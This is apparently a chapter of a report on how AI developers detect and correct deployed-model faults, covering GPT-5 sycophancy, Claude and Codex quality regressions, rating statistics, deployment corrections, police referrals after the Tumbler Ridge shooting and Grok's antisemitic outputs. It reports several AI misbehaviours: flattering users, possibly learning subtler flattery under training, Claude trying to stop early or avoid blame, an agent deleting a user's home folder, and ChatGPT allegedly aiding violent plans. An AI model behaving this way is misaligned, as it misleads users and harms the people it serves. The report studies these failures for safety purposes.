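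The clearest progress came with GPT-5. During training, OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. This time, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live traffic, not only whether people liked the new model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

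The improvement is probably real, but OpenAI had trained the model to do well on this score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that penalising obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice. If the scoring method missed subtle flattery, both the offline score and the live figures could fall while some flattery remained. For the same reason, Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on scores from their benchmark.

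OpenAI has also started testing for emotional reliance, which in April 2025 was still a research topic outside the launch process. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for an October 2025 update, introduced tests for it, and the August 2026 card reports results. These tests overlap with sycophancy but do not replace a test for it, because a chatbot could tell someone to spend more time with friends and still praise a terrible business plan.

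Outside tests suggest that sycophancy is still common. The benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues tests for it in 390 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user. In one, the user is nervous about a performance review and wants help justifying the manipulation of A/B test data. An AI judge decides whether the model gave in, praised the user too much or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its answer. The tested models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%.

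These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers selected difficult scenarios. They also did not test GPT-4o, so the result can't show how much OpenAI's models have improved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared older and newer models by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and counting the arguments for and against what the user was leaning towards. Every model gave more arguments for than against, and there was no significant trend after 2024. This result combines all the companies and covers only first replies about economic decisions, so ChatGPT could still have improved.

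Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the kind of fix that OpenAI used on the Sunday night. A system prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first reduced its sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the prompt increased how often the model ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, from 0.9% to 15.5% of cases. A more balanced prompt reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the model colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules. A quick prompt change can therefore be effective, but developers need to check for side effects.

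The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial test of whether OpenAI now takes warning signs more seriously. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the model's responses broke the company's safety policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI launched it anyway because it had seen no increase in such responses in live tests, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

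As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a warning. The decision was easier to defend this time because the live test was designed to detect harmful responses rather than measure user satisfaction, and because OpenAI published the bad result. But a small live test may include few conversations about self-harm, and the card's account of this decision does not give the number.

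One of OpenAI's tests for false statements now consists of conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. This is a safer use of complaints because it helps the company check later models without rewarding them for being liked. It works only for errors that users notice, so it would not have helped with the people who wrote to Altman in March.

User feedback has since also pushed OpenAI back toward a more flattering model. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained of losing the personality they were attached to. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman responded by bringing GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October he promised a new version that would behave more like it. That month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users.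 Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

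## Claude quality complaints in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and again in 2026, Claude users complained that the model had got worse. This complaint was vaguer than the one about GPT-4o flattering people, which anyone could prove by posting one screenshot. The Claude users were right both times, but Anthropic's internal tests had missed the faults, and the company needed weeks to work out what was wrong.

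The table lists the six faults. The 2025 details come from the post-mortem cited earlier, and the 2026 details come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, reaching all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | Anthropic did not run quality tests continuously on its live servers |
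| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers and code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No test looked for unexpected characters |
| A compiler bug made Claude overlook the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The bug came and went with unrelated conditions |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
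| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | It happened only after an hour's pause, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| An instruction made Claude Code's answers too short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | The first set of tests was too narrow |

### The server bugs of 2025

Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's mid-sized model. The company had set up some servers for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. A routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers, where they got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers. This accidentally raised the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

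The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get bad responses repeatedly while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and it affected almost no requests on Google's.

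The stray characters, such as the Thai script mentioned earlier, were easier to recognise. The same bug caused obvious syntax errors in code. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice about malformed responses from Opus 4.1, which lasted 56.5 hours until Anthropic rolled back an update. The dates and symptoms match this bug. If it was the same bug, Anthropic fixed it for Opus 4.1 on 28 August but left it in Sonnet 4 for another five days.

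To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks from the most likely. On one type of chip, the compiler bug sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most likely candidates to return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

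Anthropic first found the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5. Complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug then led engineers to look there, and they rolled back the change for that model too. Anthropic announced two resolved bugs on 9 September and added Opus 3 three days later, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). Engineers never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

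Before each release, Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried the new version on a small group of users. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code, sees the error message and fixes it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a pass, even though the user saw the mistake and waited longer.

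### The Claude Code changes of 2026

All three changes in 2026 were in Claude Code, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools, and none of them affected the model itself.

The first one began with users complaining that Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that a "medium" effort setting made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company restored the old one. The earlier feedback had come mostly from users who were bothered by the wait, because those who were happy to wait for a better answer had no reason to write in.

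The caching bug did more damage to long sessions. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. The bug made Claude Code delete it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

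The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code in their own work, but an internal experiment made the bug hard to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the same code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

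The last change was a system prompt line that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Why the complaints were hard to read

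In both post-mortems, Anthropic says that it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. At any time, some users are unhappy with Claude's answers. Once several faults overlapped, users also had different experiences to report. In late March 2026, one user might have reported shallow answers, another forgetfulness and a third no problem at all, and all three could have been correct.

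Some symptoms also had an innocent explanation. The caching bug made Claude reprocess text that it would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast. But on 26 March, the day the bug shipped, the company also announced that allowances would run out faster at busy times. According to VentureBeat (2026), it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Users who ran out early could reasonably blame the new policy, and so could the staff who read their complaints.

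Growth also makes raw complaint counts misleading. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. If usage grew as fast, complaints would have more than tripled without any change in quality. The developer needs to divide complaints by usage, but it can't do this properly for Reddit posts because it doesn't know how many of its users post there.

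The privacy rules described earlier also kept engineers from opening most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The engineers could still look at the timing of complaints, but when negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody immediately suspected that a routine traffic change made that day was the cause.

### How many ratings it takes to see a fault

A simple calculation shows why a small fault is so hard to see in ratings. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of the normal answers they rate and 30% of the degraded ones. If a share f of answers is degraded, the overall share of negative ratings is:

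0.10 × (1 − f) + 0.30 × f

With a fault in 0.8% of requests, the total rises from 10% to 10.16%. With a fault in 16%, it rises to 13.2%.

To find out whether such a rise is more than chance, a developer can compare ratings from before and after. Select Statistics, a statistics consultancy, gives a standard formula for the number of ratings needed in each period:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

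Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of negative ratings before and after. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For the small fault, the formula gives:

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0913) / 0.0016² ≈ 555,000 ratings in each period

For the large one, the formula gives about 1,570. The difference between p₁ and p₂ is 20 times as large, and the formula squares that difference, so the developer needs only about 1/350 as many ratings.

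If users rated 0.6% of responses, as the Google developers in the earlier study did, collecting 555,000 ratings would take about 93 million responses before the fault and another 93 million after it. For the large fault, about 260,000 responses before and 260,000 after would be enough. But the real fault reached 16% only in its worst hour, so a developer would have needed to collect those ratings very quickly.

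The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, whereas real ratings drift. Students leave for the summer, or a new feature attracts people with harder questions. Suppose such things move the true rate of negative ratings up and down from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. More ratings per day don't remove this drift, so the developer has to average over more days:

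7.84 × 2 × 0.5² / 0.16² ≈ 153 days in each period

This holds even with unlimited ratings, and it assumes that each day's drift is independent of the previous day's. The real routing fault stayed near 0.8% for only 24 days before it grew.

Comparing answers that different servers give during the same period is far more efficient, because the drift then affects both groups. The developer needs about 59 ratings from each group to distinguish 30% negative ratings from 10%. To get that many from the faulty servers, which would supply 0.8% of ratings, it would have to collect about 7,400 in total. However, the developer has to think of comparing the servers, and if it tries 100 different comparisons at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

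According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI upgraded the feedback command in its coding assistant, Codex, in October 2025 after complaints about the assistant. The upgrade let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it.

Offline evaluations have the same problem with small samples. Suppose a model passes 60% of coding tasks and a new system prompt lowers this to 57%. By the formula, a developer would need about 4,200 attempts with each prompt to detect the drop reliably. Testing both prompts on the same tasks can reduce this number, but a test with a few hundred attempts could easily show no decline.

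### What Laurenzo's analysis added

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She based this on an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading or editing a file.

benvanik (2026) gives the full version of the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude produced it from his data. Its main finding was that Claude had largely stopped reading code before changing it.

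| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are much more useful to an engineer than a complaint that Claude has become lazy. Anthropic could calculate the number of files read per edit for other users, see when it changed and compare the date with its list of updates. It could also test a proposed fix by checking whether the number went back up. The analysis recommends monitoring how often users have to tell Claude to keep going, as an early warning.

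The evidence has several weaknesses. All the logs seem to come from one very heavy user, who went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five to ten or more in early March. More sessions are harder to supervise, which could account for some of the interruptions. Most of his January logs were also missing because Claude had deleted them.

A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid blame was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote the script in response to these incidents, so the lack of earlier triggers may only mean that it wasn't running yet.

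Anthropic disputed part of the analysis. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code (bcherny on the forum Hacker News), pointed out that the company had started hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen, which left less of it in users' logs. He said this did not change how much Claude reasoned. That is a good objection to the claim that hiding the reasoning had lowered quality, but it doesn't explain why Claude was reading fewer files.

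InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the three causes in Anthropic's post-mortem. The symptoms look similar, but the timing fits poorly. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February, 2.8 a week later and 1.6 by the week of 30 March, so two-thirds of the fall happened in mid-February, before Anthropic had made any of the three changes.

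A more likely cause of the February fall is "adaptive thinking", which lets the model adjust how long it reasons. Cherny wrote that it had become the default on 9 February. The post-mortem does not list it as a fault, and the user may also have been giving Claude different work that month, so the cause is still unclear.

A much smaller report produced stronger evidence about adaptive thinking. Another user gave Cherny the feedback IDs for five bad sessions, which let him open the transcripts and check them against Anthropic's records. Cherny found that all the requests had used high effort, so the new default could not have caused the problem. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One commenter said this made a huge difference, but another,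 who tried it in new sessions, still got poor results.

Five transcripts can't show how common a fault is, but they let an engineer rule out one explanation and find another within a day. In the April post-mortem, Anthropic says the fixes were ultimately made possible by users who sent their sessions with `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples.

Anthropic's public replies did not encourage users to report problems. Its staff repeatedly denied that it had secretly weakened Claude, and Cherny's team closed Laurenzo's issue. The company still maintains that it never degrades its models on purpose. But most users wanted to know whether something was broken, and something was broken while the denials were circulating. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) notes that about seven weeks passed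 between the first change and the full explanation.

### Waves of complaints without a confirmed fault

Developers have some reason to be sceptical of complaints that a model has got worse, because users often make them when nobody can find a fault. In 2024, many people agreed with a popular Reddit post claiming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been "dumbed down". According to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* (2024), Anthropic investigated, found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. A similar wave of complaints had occurred that April.

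The Decoder suggests that users' expectations rise over time and that answers naturally vary. Chance alone can leave many users unhappy. If 5% of answers are bad and a million people each ask 20 questions a day, about 16,000 of them would get four or more bad answers on an average day. If a few hundred of those people post about it, the model seems to have become much worse, and others start to notice mistakes they would previously have ignored.

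Still, Anthropic may have missed a fault, as its evaluations missed several a year later. Its statement that it had changed nothing is better evidence against a fault than its failure to find a widespread problem, since all six faults in the table followed a change.

The complaints about Codex in autumn 2025 led OpenAI to search much more thoroughly for causes. Complaints had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September, but OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its product metrics or its own use of Codex. It moved all its employees to the same set-up as the public, removed more than 60 optional settings and began triaging over 100 reports a day. A small team spent a week solely on proposing and checking possible causes.

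Tibo reports that they found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation several times. A bug also made it switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had complained that Codex was getting slower, although measured delays had become shorter. In a few of the submitted sessions, the model kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time.

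Some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. Users were connecting it to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests suggested that it worked best with simple set-ups, so a person who kept adding tools could get worse results even if the model hadn't changed.

Even this search seems to have missed a fault that had shipped on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes the fault, which involved a security measure that ran each time the program started. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with its cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

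False evidence can also circulate during a real incident. On 12 April 2026, the makers of a test called BridgeBench announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and said this proved Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By the date of the announcement, Anthropic had already fixed two of its three faults and had not yet introduced the last.

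A noisy test can also coincide with a real fault. In January 2026, users discussed an outside tracker that appeared to run 50 coding tasks once a day. A co-author of the coding benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, because chance could explain much of the movement in the tracker's scores. If the model normally passes 60% of tasks, a daily score based on 50 of them can be 14 points too high or too low by chance. But in the same discussion, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that had lasted from 26 to 28 January.

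Complaints continued after the April fixes. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote in July that Claude increasingly misread his intentions and suspected him of asking about something sinister. The cause could be a fault, a side effect of stricter safety measures or a run of bad luck, and one person's experience isn't enough to tell which.

Developers should therefore investigate a wave of complaints without assuming the complaints are correct. Ignoring a real problem can leave millions of people with a faulty product, while investigating a false alarm might take a team of engineers a week. The Codex team's investigation also found some bugs worth fixing.

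### From poor quality to harm

Quality faults are unusually easy for users to notice and report. Programmers use Claude Code all day, can see when a program fails and often know how to document a bug. Some harmful behaviour is just as visible. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that this happened most often when people gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

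OpenAI noticed this without needing 555,000 ratings. Triage matters more than statistics for severe and obvious harms, because a single credible report of a lost home folder justifies an investigation, while a single report of a mediocre answer does not.

Large developers can also detect changes in how often fairly rare harms occur, if users report some of them. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a faulty update doubles this rate, and users report 5% of cases. By the same formula, the developer would need about 4.7 million conversations before the update and 4.7 million after, which would produce roughly 24 and 47 reports. A popular chatbot can have that many conversations in a day. In practice, false reports and drift would raise the number of conversations needed, and so would a form that files these reports under "inaccurate".

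Other harms have no signs that users would notice. Fortune reported that cybersecurity professionals were warning of dangerously degraded code from Claude. If Claude edits a file it hasn't read, it may remove a check that keeps strangers out of a customer database. The program still runs, so the programmer sees no problem until somebody breaks in.

People are also less likely to notice a drop in quality when they aren't watching the model work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that drops are obvious in interactive use but go unnoticed in automated work until three tasks later. As people leave agents to work alone for longer, a developer should expect fewer complaints for the same number of faults. It may have to search its own logs instead, as Anthropic later did for security incidents.

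Ratings can even improve when answers get worse. In the example above, users gave a thumbs-down to 30% of degraded answers. Suppose an update instead makes 16% of answers flattering, as GPT-4o's did on a larger scale, and users give a thumbs-down to only 5% of those. The overall share of negative ratings would then fall from 10% to 9.2%. With enough ratings, the developer could be very confident that something had changed, and would probably conclude the update was an improvement.

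## Escalation and rapid remediation

Once staff believe a report, they must decide how to limit the harm and whether anyone outside the company needs to know. Waiting leaves people exposed to the fault, but a hasty decision can cut off customers who did nothing wrong or send police to an innocent person's home.

### Five kinds of correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping people design a deadly virus, but the same actions work for smaller harms. The table gives its five categories of action and the problems each typically causes for people who depend on the product.

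| Correction | What the developer can do | What users can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | People banned by mistake lose their tool and perhaps their past work |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, actions, users or applications | Heavy users have to stop partway through a job |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter answers, reset long sessions, limit how far the model acts alone, or train it away from a subject | Harmless requests on the same subject fail too |
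| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser | Companies have to redesign products that relied on that use |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Every product built on the model stops working |

Developers can combine these actions and apply them narrowly. In the earlier dosing example, the developer could block answers that give a child's dose and leave everything else running. Parents would lose a useful service for a few days, but a student using the same chatbot to write an essay would be unaffected.

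An approved list protects the customers whom an interruption would harm most. In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already approved, such as emergency services. In another scenario, attackers have a leaked model that is good at hacking and could break into approved accounts, so the company withdraws its model from everyone.

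Shutting down a model causes more disruption the longer it has been on sale. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either by then. They warn that suddenly shutting down a model that power companies or hospitals have built into their work could kill people. It could also drive customers to less careful competitors. A rollback like OpenAI's with GPT-4o is less disruptive because users keep a working product, but it requires an earlier version that is safe enough to bring back.

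None of these actions works on copies of a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, because the developer no longer controls those copies.

### Preparing before an incident

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers settle in advance which dangers to expect, what evidence triggers which action, who has the authority to decide, and what customers will use in the meantime. They suggest giving the job to a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. Some triggers can be automatic, which helps when a failure spreads within minutes, but staff also need to be able to act manually when the automatic system misses something or the decision requires careful thought.

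If a clinic uses a model to sort urgent messages from patients, its contract should allow the developer to restrict the model without notice, and the clinic should have nurses ready to sort the messages by hand. An untested backup may fail when it is needed, for example because only two nurses know how to use the old system.

Employees also need a way to report concerns. At OpenAI, the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update had no formal test result to support their concerns. In September 2026, the company began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

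OpenAI's fastest controls apply to models it hasn't released. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards from training to deployment. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reports that OpenAI trains models without internet access, halts training automatically if a model gets online, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its newsroom page, *Safety*.

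If OpenAI stops a research model, it loses some computing time, whereas stopping ChatGPT would cut off hundreds of millions of people. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), individual users of released products may lose access if they break the rules, but this does not repair a faulty model. For extreme risks, the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to replace a released model with a less capable one if it could not make the model safe enough by other means.

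### The Tumbler Ridge case

Restricting a product is not enough when a user can do harm without it. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, dated 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

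TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the chats described gun violence and that OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered doing so, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). It contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police, only after the shooting. OpenAI had detected the chats without a user complaint, so the failure, if it was one, was in escalation.

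OpenAI's 2025 policy set a high threshold for referring conversations to police. Reviewers could do so if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. If a person wrote about killing people for weeks without naming a place or a day, reviewers could reasonably conclude that no threat was imminent.

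According to O'Leary, OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

It is unclear when the rules changed. O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and reported no answer. If the looser criteria were already in force by February, OpenAI could have caught the case by applying them to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year.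 OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm to BetaKit that it would. Rechecking seems well worth the effort whenever a threshold drops, because the software has already found these cases and reviewers have already read them.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She used a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting repeat offenders missed and the company discovered only after her name became public. In November 2026, a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on 3D-printed weapons accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI also needed to fix the model, which calling the police would not have done.

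Outsiders still can't judge how alarming the flagged chats were. The RCMP investigation was still open in July. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. The commissioner opened an investigation in June, when the company had not complied, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

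### When to tell the police

The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). To prove this, the province would have to show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, and that this would still have made a difference eight months later. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

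The argument for a duty to warn doesn't depend on certainty about this case. OpenAI's reviewers had read something that the shooter's neighbours and teachers may never have seen, and making a phone call is a small burden compared with the loss of eight lives. The law already places a similar duty on some professionals. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Canadian ministers told OpenAI that they would legislate if it did not change its protocols, according to The Logic. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that merely restricting access to chatbots would leave companies without rules for responding when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

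Unlike a therapist, a reviewer at OpenAI doesn't know the user, who may be writing a crime novel. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that companies should be more open about how they decide whether to report users, rather than report more of them. A lower threshold for reporting would send more private conversations to the police, and people who fear their own violent thoughts may stop discussing them with anyone.

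To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the owners would go on to attack someone.

| Threshold | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 96 | 6 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 9 | 1,991 | 1 |

The looser rule leads to reports on five more attackers and 1,895 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or 379 for each extra attacker. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do next. Most people would probably accept a quiet check of gun licences, but if armed officers break down doors, some of the 1,895 may get hurt. The police also have to find the nine attackers among 2,000 reports and may run out of time.

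A case in Brazil shows the harm a mistaken referral could do. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They accused him of spending about two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet on 13 August 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just invited the user to continue a story. If the accusation is true, however, the referral may have saved the child.

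OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and said they were disrupting violent plots. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Readers therefore cannot work out the precision or recall of the referrals from this number. OpenAI cited the Brazilian case in support, but the man had been in custody since around 20 June, so that referral must have come before the quarter began. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the share of referrals that police judged credible.

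OpenAI can also take steps between banning a user and calling the police. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. After a first human review, a limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI contacts the police only if the risk to others is imminent and credible. Users can appeal bans. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a warning when staff see signs of acute distress, and OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact. Such a warning is less drastic than a police report, but it requires someone to have set it up, and warning the contact would be a bad idea if they were the person under threat.

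How quickly a referral arrives also depends on its route. The Brazilian referral passed through two governments. In her letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which should save time when a threat is imminent.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, users of the social network X saw Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praise Adolf Hitler, call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. Grok replies publicly to posts on X, so millions of people could see the fault within hours, and xAI's main problem was stopping the chatbot quickly.

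xAI gave its account in an apology posted on X on 12 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code that feeds instructions to the bot. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. They told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok therefore joined in.

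xAI says it noticed Grok's bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3 p.m. The fault was live for 16 hours. Most of the night had passed before anyone at xAI noticed, and switching the bot off took several more hours. A rule prepared in advance, such as "if Grok praises Hitler in more than a handful of replies, stop all replies", could have shortened the second delay. Stopping the replies would have done little harm, since few people depend on a bot that comments on social media posts.

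To find the cause, xAI removed instructions one at a time and checked how the replies changed. It then deleted the old instructions, replayed threads that had triggered bad replies, added monitoring and published the new system prompt. The response was reasonably thorough, and xAI explained it within four days.

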